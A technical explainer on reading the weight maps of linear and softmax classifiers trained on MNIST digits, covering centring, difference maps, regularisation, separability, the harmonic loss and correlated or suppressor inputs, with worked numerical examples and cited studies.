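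Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, measured how far the average weight vector drifted in a softmax classifier with 512 classes. After 300 steps it had moved a distance of 0.66 under Adam, and only by rounding error under plain gradient descent. Maps from an Adam-trained classifier may therefore share a pattern that has no effect on its predictions. Subtracting the average map from all ten after training removes this pattern.

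*A proof of convergence of multi-class logistic regression network* (2019) gives conditions under which the loss has at most one minimum when the weights are centred, so that each input's weights sum to zero across the classes. These conditions fail if any pixel is blank in every training image, because that pixel's weights never affect the loss.

### How a positive weight can lower a probability

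Centring settles which numbers to draw, but not whether ink makes a class more likely. The logarithm of p_k is z_k minus the logarithm of e^(z₀) + … + e^(z₉). If a pixel gains ink, the first term rises at the rate w_k and the second at the rate Σ p_j w_j, the average of the pixel's weights with each class weighted by its current probability. Multiplying by p_k gives the slope of the probability itself:

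p_k (w_k − Σ p_j w_j).

The probability of a class rises only if its weight exceeds this average. The average depends on the image, because the probabilities do. For the pixel with weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0:

| Digit | Weight | Centred weight | Slope at probabilities ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | Slope at probabilities 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | −1.17 | −0.389 | −0.263 |
| 5 | 1.5 | −0.17 | −0.056 | +0.156 |
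| 8 | 3.0 | +1.33 | +0.444 | +0.106 |

When the three digits are equally likely, the weighted average is 1.67. Ink then lowers the probability of a 5, although the 5's weight is positive, because it raises the score for 8 more. When the image is probably a 3, the average is 0.875, and ink raises the probability of a 5 although the 5's centred weight is negative. Most of that increase comes from a drop in the probability of a 3. The slope for 5 has opposite signs on these two images, so no single number for this pixel, however centred, could have the right sign for both.

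Ink at this pixel always makes an 8 more likely and a 3 less likely, because those digits have the highest and lowest weights there and the weighted average lies between them. *Changes in predicted probabilities for multinomial logit* applies this rule to a survey question with five possible answers. Graduates are more likely to answer "to think for oneself" and less likely to answer "to obey", but the coefficients alone do not give the direction for the other three answers. In the digit classifier, the rule gives the direction for only two of the ten digits at each pixel.

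The reversal also happens in real data. Rodríguez works through a model of whether people are at school, at home or at work, with school as the reference class. The average predicted probability of working is lower for black people (72.8%) than for others (77.1%), even though the coefficient of being black is positive for work. The coefficient for home is larger, at 0.813, which multiplies the odds of home against school by 2.25.

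### Choosing the common shift for the reader's benefit

The ambiguity is larger in an additive model, where each input has one curve per class. Adding the same function to all of an input's curves leaves the predictions unchanged, so the shift can differ at every value of the input. *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with six toy models that have three classes and a single input. The three curves all rise in one model, all fall in another, and oscillate in a third. All six models make the same predictions, in which the probability of one class rises throughout and the probabilities of the other two fall.

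Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms for choosing among such versions. Monotonicity requires each curve to rise and fall with the logarithm of its class's predicted probability, averaged over all cases with a given value of the input. Smoothness selects the version with the smallest total of squared slopes and jumps, so the curves have no bumps that the predictions don't require.

Their post-processing method takes a trained model and chooses the common shift separately at each value of the input. If smoothness were the only goal, the method would subtract the average slope of all the classes, which is ordinary centring. If that makes a curve slope in a direction that violates monotonicity, the method adjusts the amount it subtracts just enough to make that curve flat.

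Suppose every image with a certain amount of ink at the example pixel has probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Centring would subtract 1.67 from each slope, giving the 5 a slope of −0.17 even though its probability is rising. The method therefore subtracts 1.5 instead, and the slopes become −1.0, 0 and 1.5. The curve for the 5 is then flat, even though its probability rises at 0.156 per unit of ink, faster than the 8's. The axiom allows this because it rules out only slopes in the wrong direction.

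The method guarantees that predictions stay the same and that no curve runs against the average change in its class's log-probability. A curve can still run against the change in an individual image. It can also run against the change in the average probability, because averaging logarithms gives small probabilities more influence. Suppose two images have the same ink at the example pixel. The first has probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35 for a 3, a 5 and an 8, and the second has 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. As ink is added, the log-probability of a 5 changes at a rate of −0.475 in the first image and +0.935 in the second, which average +0.23. But the probability of a 5 changes at rates of −0.285 and +0.037, which average −0.12. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the guarantee when they write that the processed curves agree with the trend of the class probabilities.

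They also note that the method works for multiclass logistic regression. Another drawback for a weight map is that the correction may differ between light grey and black, because the averages can change with the amount of ink in a pixel. The pixel's straight line in the linear model can then become a curve, so the pixel would no longer have a single weight to draw.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on records of all live births in the United States in 2011. Their model sorted infants into 12 classes: alive, ten specific causes of death, and death from other causes. The usual plot sets the curve for "alive" to zero and shows the other classes relative to it. All 11 of the other curves fell as birth weight rose to 3,000 grams and as the Apgar score, a rating of a newborn's health, rose from 0 to 9. A medical expert found these plots misleading and asked why the risk did not differ more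 by cause.

After processing, the curves showed different patterns for different causes of death. The smallest babies had a higher risk of dying from complications of preterm birth, only a slightly higher risk of sudden unexpected death, and a lower risk of dying in an accident. The risk from congenital malformations peaked at a birth weight of about 1.5 kilograms. Medical experts confirmed that these patterns fit existing knowledge. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since Zhang and colleagues did not test whether readers in general draw more accurate conclusions from the processed curves.

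The original plots did correctly show how the odds of each cause of death against survival change with birth weight. For an infant who is almost certain to live, the weighted average in the slope formula is close to the slope for "alive", so a curve drawn relative to "alive" is also a good guide to whether the probability rises or falls. More than 99% of the infants in the data survived. The two readings differ mainly for infants whose survival is in doubt, for whom a doctor would most want to compare the causes.

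*ParamBoost* (Salvadé and Hillel, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the modeller assign an input to only one class. If a white blood cell count enters only the logit for blood cancer, the slope formula reduces to w × p(1 − p), as in a two-class model, so the sign of the weight is reliable again. This suits inputs that concern a single outcome. But a pixel in the middle of the frame helps distinguish nearly all the digits, so restricting it to one digit would make the classifier worse.

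### Ten separate models

Another way to get ten maps is to train ten two-class models, each separating one digit from all the others. This removes the shift ambiguity, because adding a list of numbers to the weights of one such model changes its predictions. A positive weight in the model for 5 means ink at that pixel raises that model's probability of a 5 on every image.

That simplicity comes from restricting what the model can represent. In the softmax example, ink at the upper-left pixel is evidence for a 5 if the alternative is a 3 and evidence against a 5 if the alternative is an 8. A separate model for 5 has to use the same weight for that pixel to distinguish 5s from both 3s and 8s, so the weight is a compromise that depends on how many of each the training set contains.

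The ten models also need a rule for combining them, since their probabilities may not sum to one. For the same image, the model for 3 might give a probability of 0.6 and the model for 8 a probability of 0.7. If the user divides each probability by the total, the final probability of a 3 again depends on all ten models, and a pixel's positive weight in the model for 3 no longer guarantees that increasing the pixel's value raises that probability.

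Weights from separate models are also hard to compare. Zhu and Hastie repeatedly discarded the genes with the smallest squared weights. With softmax, they ranked the weights of all classes together. With one-against-the-rest support vector machines, linear classifiers that give no probabilities, they ranked each class's weights separately because they considered them not comparable between classes. A shared colour scale across ten maps from separate models can mislead for the same reason.

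### Maps for a named pair

A difference map avoids both problems. To compare 3 with 7, subtract the weights for 7 from the weights for 3, pixel by pixel. Any common shift cancels in the subtraction, and so does the softmax denominator when one probability is divided by the other:

log(p₃ / p₇) = z₃ − z₇ = (b₃ − b₇) + sum of (w₃ − w₇)x.

The score for 3 minus the score for 7 is the logit of a two-class model, so everything true of a two-class classifier's weights also applies to the difference between these two maps. Adding a given amount of ink at a cell multiplies the odds of a 3 against a 7 by the same factor on every image, whatever the probabilities of the other eight digits. Contributions measured from a typical 7 explain why the classifier scores a particular image higher as a 3 than as a 7, and they don't change if the same map is added to every class.

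A centred weight is an average of such differences. For the pixel with weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0, the weight for 5 differs from the weight for 3 by +1.0, from itself by 0 and from the weight for 8 by −1.5, so the average is −0.17. A value near zero may mean that the pixel hardly distinguishes a 5 from any other digit or, as here, that strong differences cancel. The average also depends on which classes are in the model. Adding a fourth digit with a weight of 5.0, while keeping the other weights the same, would lower the centred weight for 8 from 1.33 to 0.5, but the difference between 8 and 5 would still be 1.5.

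Ten digits form 45 pairs, each with its own map, but any nine maps that link all the digits contain the same information as all 45. For example, adding the 3-minus-7 map to the 7-minus-1 map gives the 3-minus-1 map. A reader usually has a particular pair in mind, such as the correct digit and the one the classifier chose by mistake.

A difference map compares only two digits, so it does not show whether ink makes a 3 more likely overall. Ink at one pixel may favour a 3 over a 7 but favour an 8 over both, which can lower the probability of a 3 even as its odds against a 7 rise. The map for 3 minus 7 may also differ from the weights of a classifier trained only on 3s and 7s, because training on all ten digits adjusts the weights for 3 and 7 to separate them from the other eight digits too.

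## How training shapes the map

Whether a weight map looks like a digit or like static depends heavily on how the classifier was trained, and the training step shows why. Take a two-class classifier that separates 3s from 7s and computes p, the probability of a 3. As in the ten-class case, each image changes the weights in proportion to (y − p)x, where y is now 1 for a 3 and 0 for a 7. One step over the whole training set therefore changes the weights by

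step size × average of (y − p)x.

Each training step changes the map by a weighted sum of the training images. It adds each 3 multiplied by 1 − p and subtracts each 7 multiplied by p, where p is the model's probability that the image is a 3. These factors are the sizes of the model's errors, so a 7 with p = 0.9, which the model mistakes for a 3, counts 90 times as much as a 7 with p = 0.01.

### The first step is a difference of averages

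If every weight starts at zero, the model gives every image a probability of 0.5, so all the errors have the same size. Suppose half the images are 3s. Adding half of each 3, subtracting half of each 7 and averaging over all the images gives

first step = step size × ¼ × (average 3 − average 7).

The part in brackets is the class-mean difference, the average image of one class minus the average image of the other. If the average ink at a pixel is 0.6 in the 3s and 0.1 in the 7s, a step size of 0.5 gives that pixel a weight of 0.0625. After one step, the map is a blurred 3 in positive weights over a blurred 7 in negative ones, and the two cancel where the digits share ink. In the ten-digit classifier, every probability starts at 0.1, and by the same arithmetic each digit's map after one step is proportional to its own average image minus the average of all ten.

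The result depends on the classes being the same size. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) counts 6,131 3s and 6,265 7s in the training set, which is close enough for the result to hold. The 5,923 0s and 6,742 1s are less even, so the first step for that pair also contains a faint copy of the average digit, and a pixel with equal ink in both classes gets a small weight instead of zero. Starting the intercept at the log-odds of the class shares removes the copy.

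As training continues, the easy images contribute less to each step. A 3 that the model gives a probability of 0.98 enters the sum with a factor of 0.02, down from 0.5 at the start. The later steps come mostly from hard images, such as 3s that resemble 7s, and the map moves away from the averages.

A strong penalty prevents this. Suppose the user adds an L2 penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. At the minimum, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, so

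λw = average of (y − p)x.

The trained map is again a weighted sum of training images. When λ is very large, the weights are so small that the model gives every image nearly the same probability, and the right-hand side is again about a quarter of the class-mean difference. A heavily penalised classifier and a briefly trained one therefore both have faint maps with recognisable strokes.

### Pixels that never have ink

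If a pixel is blank in every training image, x is always zero there, so (y − p)x is too. The cross-entropy loss therefore never changes that pixel's weight from its starting value.

MNIST has at least 65 such pixels. *Mini-batch learning of exponential family finite mixture models* (2019) reports that 65 of the 784 pixels are zero in all 70,000 images, which leaves 719 that have ink in at least one image. A smaller collection has more constant pixels. The blog post *kaggle digit recognizer finding pixels with no variance using r* (2013) counts 76 in the training file of an online competition that uses MNIST, and 109 in a sample from that file. Many other pixels have ink in only a few images. *Model-based feature selection for neural networks* (2023) notes that both kinds are much more common in MNIST than in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format.

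Pixels that are never inked keep their starting weights, so the map has a clean border if the weights start at zero and a random one if they start at random values. The same happens in the first layer of a network with hidden layers, because the gradient for each weight there is also a multiple of the pixel's ink. *Over Parameterized Two-level Neural Networks Can Learn Near Optimal Feature Representations* (2019) shows pictures of an MNIST network's weights in which the middle has edges and strokes, while the corners look as random as the starting weights.

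Large starting values can also hide what the network has learned elsewhere in the picture. *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (2015) describes an MNIST autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Its weight pictures looked like noise when the random starting weights followed a common rule, but showed faint outlines of digits when the starting weights had a standard deviation of only 0.001. For 784 inputs, the common rule gives a standard deviation of about 0.036, 36 times as large.

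A penalty gradually removes the leftover pattern. With a step size of 0.1 and an L2 penalty of λ = 0.01, each step multiplies the weight of a never-inked pixel by 0.999, so 37% of the starting value remains after 1,000 steps. An L1 penalty instead subtracts a fixed amount at each step, so the weight reaches zero after a finite number of steps.

### From digit to noise as the penalty weakens

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) measured how the penalty changes the map for 3 against 7. They used a linear support vector machine, which computes the same kind of weighted sum as logistic regression but has a different loss. The loss for an image is zero if the image is on the correct side of the boundary by at least a set margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. A setting called C multiplies these losses, so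 a small C acts as a strong penalty on the weights.

Tanay and Griffin measured the angle between each map and the class-mean difference, treating both as arrows in 784 dimensions. An angle of 0 degrees means the two are the same picture except for contrast, and 90 degrees means they have nothing in common. They trained the classifier at seven values of C, each ten times the previous one.

| C | Angle to the class-mean difference | Appearance of the map | Error |
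|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4 degrees | Close to average 3 minus average 7 | Higher than at the next three settings |
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | Rising | Broad, smooth patches | Test error falls to its minimum at 0.01 |
| 0.1 to 10 | Rising to 83 degrees | Like random noise | Training error approaches zero while test error rises |

The angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of C, so the classifier with the lowest test error was somewhere near 45 degrees, between the most digit-like map and the noisiest. At 83 degrees, the class-mean difference accounts for less than 2% of the sum of squared weights.

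The noise comes from directions in which the images hardly vary. Tanay and Griffin removed the class-mean difference from each map and broke the remainder into patterns of pixels that vary together, ranked by how much the training images vary along each one. The maps consisted mainly of high-variance patterns up to C = 0.01, and low-variance patterns became more prominent from C = 0.1. At the best setting, each group of patterns contributed to the map in proportion to its spread in the data. The last 145 or so patterns did not contribute to any map, because the images do not vary along them at all. A pixel that is never inked is a simple example of such a pattern, and it gets no weight.

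Adding a low-variance pattern to a map changes how it looks far more than it changes the predictions. Tanay and Griffin work through an example with normally distributed data whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Turning the weights towards the low-variance direction, from 9 degrees to 81, changes only 0.2% of the classifications. A smooth map and a noisy one can therefore come from classifiers that agree on nearly every image.

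An artificial example shows how these patterns help a weakly penalised classifier fit its training images. Tanay and Griffin generated images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. The support vector machine's weights matched the class-mean difference, close to zero on the left and uniform on the right. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels, so that no general rule could get more than half of those images right. With a suitable penalty, the map moved only 3 degrees from the class-mean difference and the training error was 2.2%. With no penalty, the classifier got every training image right by memorising the pure-noise ones, which filled the map with static and left it 87 degrees from the class-mean difference.

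The same explanation probably applies to the noisy 3-versus-7 maps, since training error approached zero while test error rose. The evidence is weaker there, because nobody inserted the odd images, and Tanay and Griffin did not trace the noise to particular digits.

### Rescaling the pixels before training

Many users standardise inputs before training by dividing each one by its standard deviation. This changes how strongly the penalty restrains each weight. If a pixel has standard deviation s and raw weight w, the penalty applies to the square of the standardised weight, (s × w)², instead of w². For the border pixel with a standard deviation of 0.032, the penalty on a given raw weight is about 200 times weaker than for a central pixel with a standard deviation of 0.45.

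Standardising also changes the direction of the first training step. Dividing a pixel by its standard deviation s divides its class-mean difference by s, and converting the weight back to the original units divides by s again. The first step in raw weights is therefore proportional to the class-mean difference divided by the variance. Suppose half of 1,000 images are 3s, and the border pixel has full ink in only one image, which is a 3. Its class-mean difference is 0.002 and its variance is about 0.001, so the ratio is about 2. A central pixel with a class-mean difference of 0.7 and a variance of about 0.2 has a ratio of about 3.5. The central pixel's class-mean difference is 350 times as large as the border pixel's, but its weight after the first step is less than twice as large.

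When Tanay and Griffin normalised each pixel in images of 3s and 7s and chose the best C, their classifier's test error was 1.2%, slightly lower than without normalisation. But when they converted the weights back to the original pixels, a few pixels at the edge of the frame dominated the map, and its angle to the class-mean difference was about 86 degrees. Changing those few pixels, which lie outside the digit, could change the classification.

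Tanay and Griffin also tried whitening, which rescales the patterns of co-varying pixels so that all have equal variance. The resulting classifier did well on ordinary digits, with an error of 1.5%, but changing an image by about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to flip its classification. A few pixels in the top right corner dominated the map, because rounding in the computer's arithmetic had left a tiny variance in patterns that should have had none, and whitening magnified it. They note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would avoid this.

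Such problems are a reason to leave MNIST pixels on their common scale. *Analyzing the Structure of Handwritten Digits* (2026) does so for its statistical study, arguing that standardising would amplify background noise and distort the geometry of the images. The case is less clear for prediction, since Tanay and Griffin's normalised classifier was slightly more accurate. The rare pixels near the border evidently carry some usable information about 3s and 7s, even though a map dominated by them shows almost nothing about the strokes.

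### A map with most cells blank

The scikit-learn example uses an L1 penalty to get simpler maps. It trains the ten-digit classifier on 5,000 images and tests it on 10,000. The penalty sets 74.57% of the weights to exactly zero, which leaves about 2,000 of the 7,840 nonzero, or roughly 200 per digit. The accuracy is 82.53%, compared with about 92% for the ordinary classifiers described earlier.

Blank cells account for only part of that gap of nearly ten points, because the example also uses a twelfth of the usual training images and a loose stopping rule to save time. According to scikit-learn, an L2 penalty can give significantly better accuracy on this dataset, but the example doesn't include a matching L2 run to separate the causes.

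The blank cells have several possible explanations. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, a weight is zero at the minimum whenever the average of (y − p)x at that pixel lies between −λ and λ. A never-inked pixel always meets this condition, so at least 650 of the roughly 5,850 zeros belong to pixels that could not have mattered. A pixel with plenty of ink can also meet it if correlated neighbours already supply its information. The same can happen if the class's weight would fall in the middle of the ten classes' weights, as with the median shift described earlier.

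The example also standardises the pixels and draws the weights without converting them back to the original scale, so a pale cell near the border may represent a large change in the logit per unit of ink. To find the effect of a stray mark, a reader would first have to divide each weight by its pixel's standard deviation.

### Weights that never stop growing

The weights behind the colours also depend on training, and they can grow without limit when two classes are linearly separable. This means that some set of weights and an intercept puts every training image on the correct side of the decision boundary. Doubling those weights and the intercept doubles every logit, which makes each correct answer more probable and lowers the loss. Doubling them again lowers it further, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss.

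Most pairs of MNIST digits are linearly separable in the training set. Hajnal tested all 45 pairs with a linear program, which either finds separating weights or proves that none exist, and found that 38 are separable, including 3 and 7. The seven exceptions are 8 paired with 2, 3 or 5, 3 paired with 2 or 5, and 9 paired with 4 or 7. No digit is separable from the other nine combined. The ten-digit classifier cannot get every training image right either, because if it did, the difference between its maps for 3 and 5 would separate those two digits.

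*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows that if training continues on separable data with no penalty, the overall size of the weights grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million about doubles it. The direction of the weights, which determines everything in the picture except its contrast, approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training image.

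This happens because, as the weights grow, the error on each image shrinks exponentially with its logit, and soon only the images nearest the boundary have errors large enough to affect the gradient noticeably. The map therefore changes from an average in which every 3 and every 7 has the same influence, after one step, to a weighted sum of a few borderline images in the limit. Tanay and Griffin's weakest penalties lead towards the same boundary, so their noisy maps show roughly what unpenalised logistic regression on 3s and 7s would converge to.

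The weights would take a very long time to reach the limiting direction. Soudry and colleagues prove that the distance to it typically shrinks only as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, shows that the weights partially align much sooner, and in his simulations their direction levelled off while they were still growing. His proof covers a simplified loss and guarantees little when the margin is small. If every image has length at most 1 and the margin is 0.01, the guaranteed alignment corresponds to an angle of roughly 84 degrees.

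Soudry and colleagues argue that the slow approach helps explain why long training can improve accuracy on new data even after the training error reaches zero. In the sweep for 3s and 7s, however, test error rose as the penalty weakened. Hajnal found that the same 38 pairs remain separable when the test images are added, so some linear classifier gets every 3 and 7 in MNIST right. Training on the 60,000 training images alone evidently does not find such a classifier at any of the seven penalty settings.

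When training is unpenalised and the digits are separable, the sizes of the weights in a map have no fixed meaning. The 0s and 1s are separable too, so when a classifier like the one in the cdds-uiuc notebook gives odds of 3.7 billion to one, the figure partly reflects when training stopped or how strong the penalty was. A map drawn on its own automatic colour scale hides this, because only the numbers on the colour bar change as the weights grow.

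A single weight can grow without limit even when the classes are not separable, as with 3s and 5s. Suppose a border pixel has ink in a few 3s and in no 5s. Raising its weight in a 3-versus-5 classifier increases the predicted probability of 3 for those images and affects no others, so the loss always falls a little further. Without a penalty or early stopping, the weight has no finite best value.

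### Weights that are too large on average

Even when finite best weights exist, they tend to be too large if there are many inputs relative to the number of examples. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated data from a logistic model with known weights, using 4,000 examples and 800 inputs. The fitted weights were centred on about 1.5 times the true ones, even though a common rule of thumb treats five or ten examples per input as safe.

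That inflation turns a true weight of 0.8 into 1.2, which raises the odds ratio for a unit of ink from 2.23 to 3.32. It also turns a true logit of 2 into 3, which raises the predicted probability from the correct 0.88 to 0.95. The fitted weights were also more scattered than textbook formulas predict. In a related simulation, the fitted weights for inputs with a true weight of zero had a standard deviation of about 4.75, compared with the predicted 2.66. On a map, inflating every weight by the same factor would only raise the contrast, but the scatter would appear as speckle on pixels that should be blank.

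The theory applies only loosely to digits. Sur and Candès assume that the inputs are independent, that the fit has no penalty and that the data follow a logistic model. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the results to correlated inputs. But nobody knows whether handwriting has true weights, or what they would be, and on separable pairs the weights fitted without a penalty are infinite instead of 1.5 times too large. The scikit-learn example has 6.4 images per pixel, close to the ratio in the simulation, but its penalty shrinks the weights and may more than cancel the inflation. Still, the theory shows that thousands of images may be too few to estimate the size of 784 weights reliably.

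### A loss that produces pictures of digits

Baek and colleagues changed the loss instead of the penalty. Their harmonic loss treats the 784 weights of each digit as a point in the same space as the images, and computes the distance d_k from the image x to each digit's point w_k. The probability of digit k is

p_k = (1/d_k)ⁿ / ((1/d₀)ⁿ + … + (1/d₉)ⁿ),

where n is a number that the user chooses. The nearest point gets the highest probability. On MNIST, this classifier was right on 92.49% of the test images and the cross-entropy classifier on 92.50%, a difference of one image in 10,000. The maps looked very different. The harmonic maps resembled the ten digits, with weights of almost exactly zero around the edge, while the cross-entropy maps were hard to interpret.

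Choosing the nearest point may seem unlike choosing the largest weighted sum, but it is also a linear rule. Expanding the squared distance gives

|x − w|² = |x|² − 2w·x + |w|²,

where w·x is the weighted sum of the ink and |w|² is the sum of the squared weights. The term |x|² is the same for all ten digits, so the smallest distance belongs to the digit with the largest

w·x − |w|²/2.

This is an ordinary logit with weights w and an intercept of −|w|²/2. The harmonic classifier has the same kind of straight boundaries as softmax regression, which makes their nearly equal accuracy less surprising. But its log-odds are not linear in the ink. For 3 against 7, they are n × log(d₇/d₃), so a unit of ink at a given pixel multiplies the odds by a factor that varies from image to image.

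The identity also shows that softmax regression with intercepts can solve a task that Baek and colleagues use to claim an advantage for the harmonic loss. They trained both losses on five points in a plane, each its own class, with one point at the origin and the others around it. The harmonic loss solved the task and cross-entropy failed, which they attribute to the middle point not being linearly separable from the rest. But their cross-entropy model has no intercepts, so all five logits are zero at the origin whatever the weights are. If the outer points are at a distance of 1 from the origin, setting each class's weights to its own point and its intercept to −|w|²/2 gives the middle class a logit of 0 at the origin and the others −½.

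The losses do differ in how they treat blank pixels. For one image, gradient descent on the harmonic loss changes the weights of digit k in proportion to

(y_k − p_k)(x − w_k) / d_k².

The cross-entropy gradient has x where this formula has x − w_k. At a blank pixel, x is zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is zero, but the harmonic gradient is a multiple of −w_k. Images of digit k move the weight towards zero, and images of other digits move it away. Training can settle only where these changes balance. There, w_k is a weighted average of the training images, with positive factors for images of digit k and negative factors for the rest, unless the factors sum to zero. A pixel that is never inked is zero in every image, so its weight in w_k is also zero.

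### How much a digit-like map proves

Baek and colleagues present the harmonic maps as evidence of a more interpretable model. The maps are easier to recognise, and each can be described plainly as a point that an image must be near to count as that digit. Their clean borders are weaker evidence, because a cross-entropy classifier whose weights start at zero also has zero weights at every pixel that is never inked.

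The digit shapes partly reflect ink that does not help to tell the digits apart. Hinton's map for 9 left out the stem that a 9 shares with a 7, but a harmonic map for 9 can show it, since typical 9s have one. The choice between 9 and 7 depends on the difference between their two maps, in which most of the stem cancels. It would therefore be wrong to read the bright stem as the reason for choosing 9 over 7, even though it makes the map look like a 9. A fairer comparison of the two losses would use their difference maps.

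The nearest-point form is also not enough to produce digit shapes; those in the harmonic maps come from the loss used to train them. For almost any ten-digit softmax classifier, adding the same c to all ten maps changes no prediction, and some choice of c makes each intercept equal −|w + c|²/2, up to a constant shared by all ten. Finding that c means solving nine equations with 784 unknowns. The classifier with the noisy maps therefore makes the same decisions as a nearest-point classifier whose points may look nothing like digits.

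A recognisable map is also poor evidence of accuracy. The harmonic and cross-entropy classifiers each made about 750 errors on the test images, and their totals differed by one. The 3-versus-7 classifier with the most digit-like map made more errors than classifiers with less recognisable maps. Even with nearly equal accuracy, the harmonic and cross-entropy classifiers could give different answers on as many as 1,501 test images.

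How a map looks is better evidence about robustness, at least in the 3-versus-7 sweep. As the penalty weakened and the maps turned to noise, Tanay and Griffin could make the classifier score a typical 3 as a 7 with smaller changes to the image. Researchers disagree about whether people can recognise the digits in the smoother maps, but the size of the change needed doesn't depend on whether they can.

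## Correlated pixels and weights on uninformative inputs

A pen stroke darkens many neighbouring pixels at once, so training can divide the weight among them in many ways. In the extreme case, two pixels have the same ink, x, in every image. Together they add

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

to the logit, so the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights. If the best sum is 1, the weights can be 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or 3 and −2, and every image gets the same probability. With 3 and −2, the map shows one pixel as evidence for the class and its twin as evidence against it.

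### How training splits a shared weight

The penalty on large weights affects which version training produces.

| Weights | Sum of squares (L2) | Sum of absolute values (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and −2 | 13 | 5 |

If two pixels always have the same value, an L2 penalty is smallest when their weights are equal. An L1 penalty rules out opposite signs but is the same for every other split of their combined weight, so the result depends on details of the software. One pixel may get the whole weight and the other zero, which leaves a blank cell in the map.

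Without a penalty, every split of the sum between the two weights is equally good. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its starting value. For example, two weights that start at 0.05 and −0.05 and must sum to 0.06 end at 0.08 and −0.02, with opposite signs only because of their random starting values.

Neighbouring pixels in real digits are similar rather than identical. Their joint term in the logit can be rewritten as

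w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂).

Most images with ink in the pair help determine the sum of the two weights. Only images in which the two pixels differ help determine the difference between the weights, and there may be few of them.

Linear regression shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two inputs have equal variance and true weights of 0.5 each, and that each estimate would have a standard error of 0.1 if the inputs were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.99, the variance of each estimate is multiplied by 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, and the standard error rises to 0.71. The sum of the weights still has a standard error of only 0.10, but the standard error of their difference is 1.41. If a researcher refitted the model on many new samples, the two weights would have opposite signs nearly half the time.

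Opposite signs on neighbouring pixels can carry information. Weights of 3 and −2 respond to the difference in ink between the pixels, which shows where the edge of a stroke lies and may help to separate two digits. Retraining on resampled images is a useful check, because a sign that reflects a consistent difference should usually stay the same.

Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, build this idea into a definition of interpretability for maps of brain activity. They average the cosine of the angle between an ideal map and the map from each resampled training set, so maps that change a lot between samples score poorly. But the ideal map is the weight vector of a perfect linear classifier, which can have large weights on inputs that carry no information about the label, as the next examples show.

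The freedom to split weights is one case of a more general problem, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well but lead to different conclusions about which inputs matter. In 2019, Aaron Fisher, Cynthia Rudin and Francesca Dominici proposed that analysts report the range of an input's importance across all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as the best one. A single weight map shows only one point in that range. For either of two identical pixels, the range would start at zero, because some equally accurate model leaves that pixel out.

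### Why an uninformative input can need a large weight

Identical pixels carry the same information about the digit, but correlation can also lead to a large weight on an input that carries no information about it.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood test for diabetes in patients who ate breakfast when they shouldn't have. In their simplified model,

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise,

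where carbohydrate is the number of grams eaten, diabetes is 0 or 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen percent of patients have diabetes, and what they ate is unrelated to whether they have it.

The best classifier for these data is linear, with logit weights of 0.4 on glucose and −0.16 on carbohydrate. A glucose reading of 149 after 60 grams of carbohydrate means a 99.8% probability of diabetes, but the same reading after 110 grams means only 15%. The carbohydrate weight is negative because it subtracts the meal's effect from the glucose reading, not because a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

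Carbohydrate is a suppressor here, an input that carries no information about the label by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another input. Images can contain suppressors too. If uneven lighting darkens a stroke and the bare paper beside it equally, a classifier can subtract the paper's brightness from the stroke's. *EXACT* (2024), which describes a platform for testing explanation methods, mentions that smoothing the noise in synthetic images correlates pixels outside a shape with pixels inside it, so the outside pixels become suppressors.

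MNIST images have clean backgrounds, so this source is absent. But a pixel that is inked equally often in 3s and 7s could still act as a suppressor if its value indicated how thick the writer's pen was.

### The two-input example in full

The standard worked example comes from brain imaging, where researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain responds to a task. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses two equally common classes, + and −, and two normally distributed inputs, x₁ and x₂. The class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the mean of x₁ differs between the classes. Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30.

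For such data, the optimal weights are the inverse of the covariance matrix times the difference between the class means, which is (3, 0):

w₁ = 0.15 × 3 / 0.063 = 7.14

w₂ = 0.30 × 3 / 0.063 = 14.29,

where 0.063 = 1.02 × 0.15 − 0.30² is the determinant of the matrix. The weights are proportional to (1, 2), so the input that says nothing about the class has twice the weight of the one that does.

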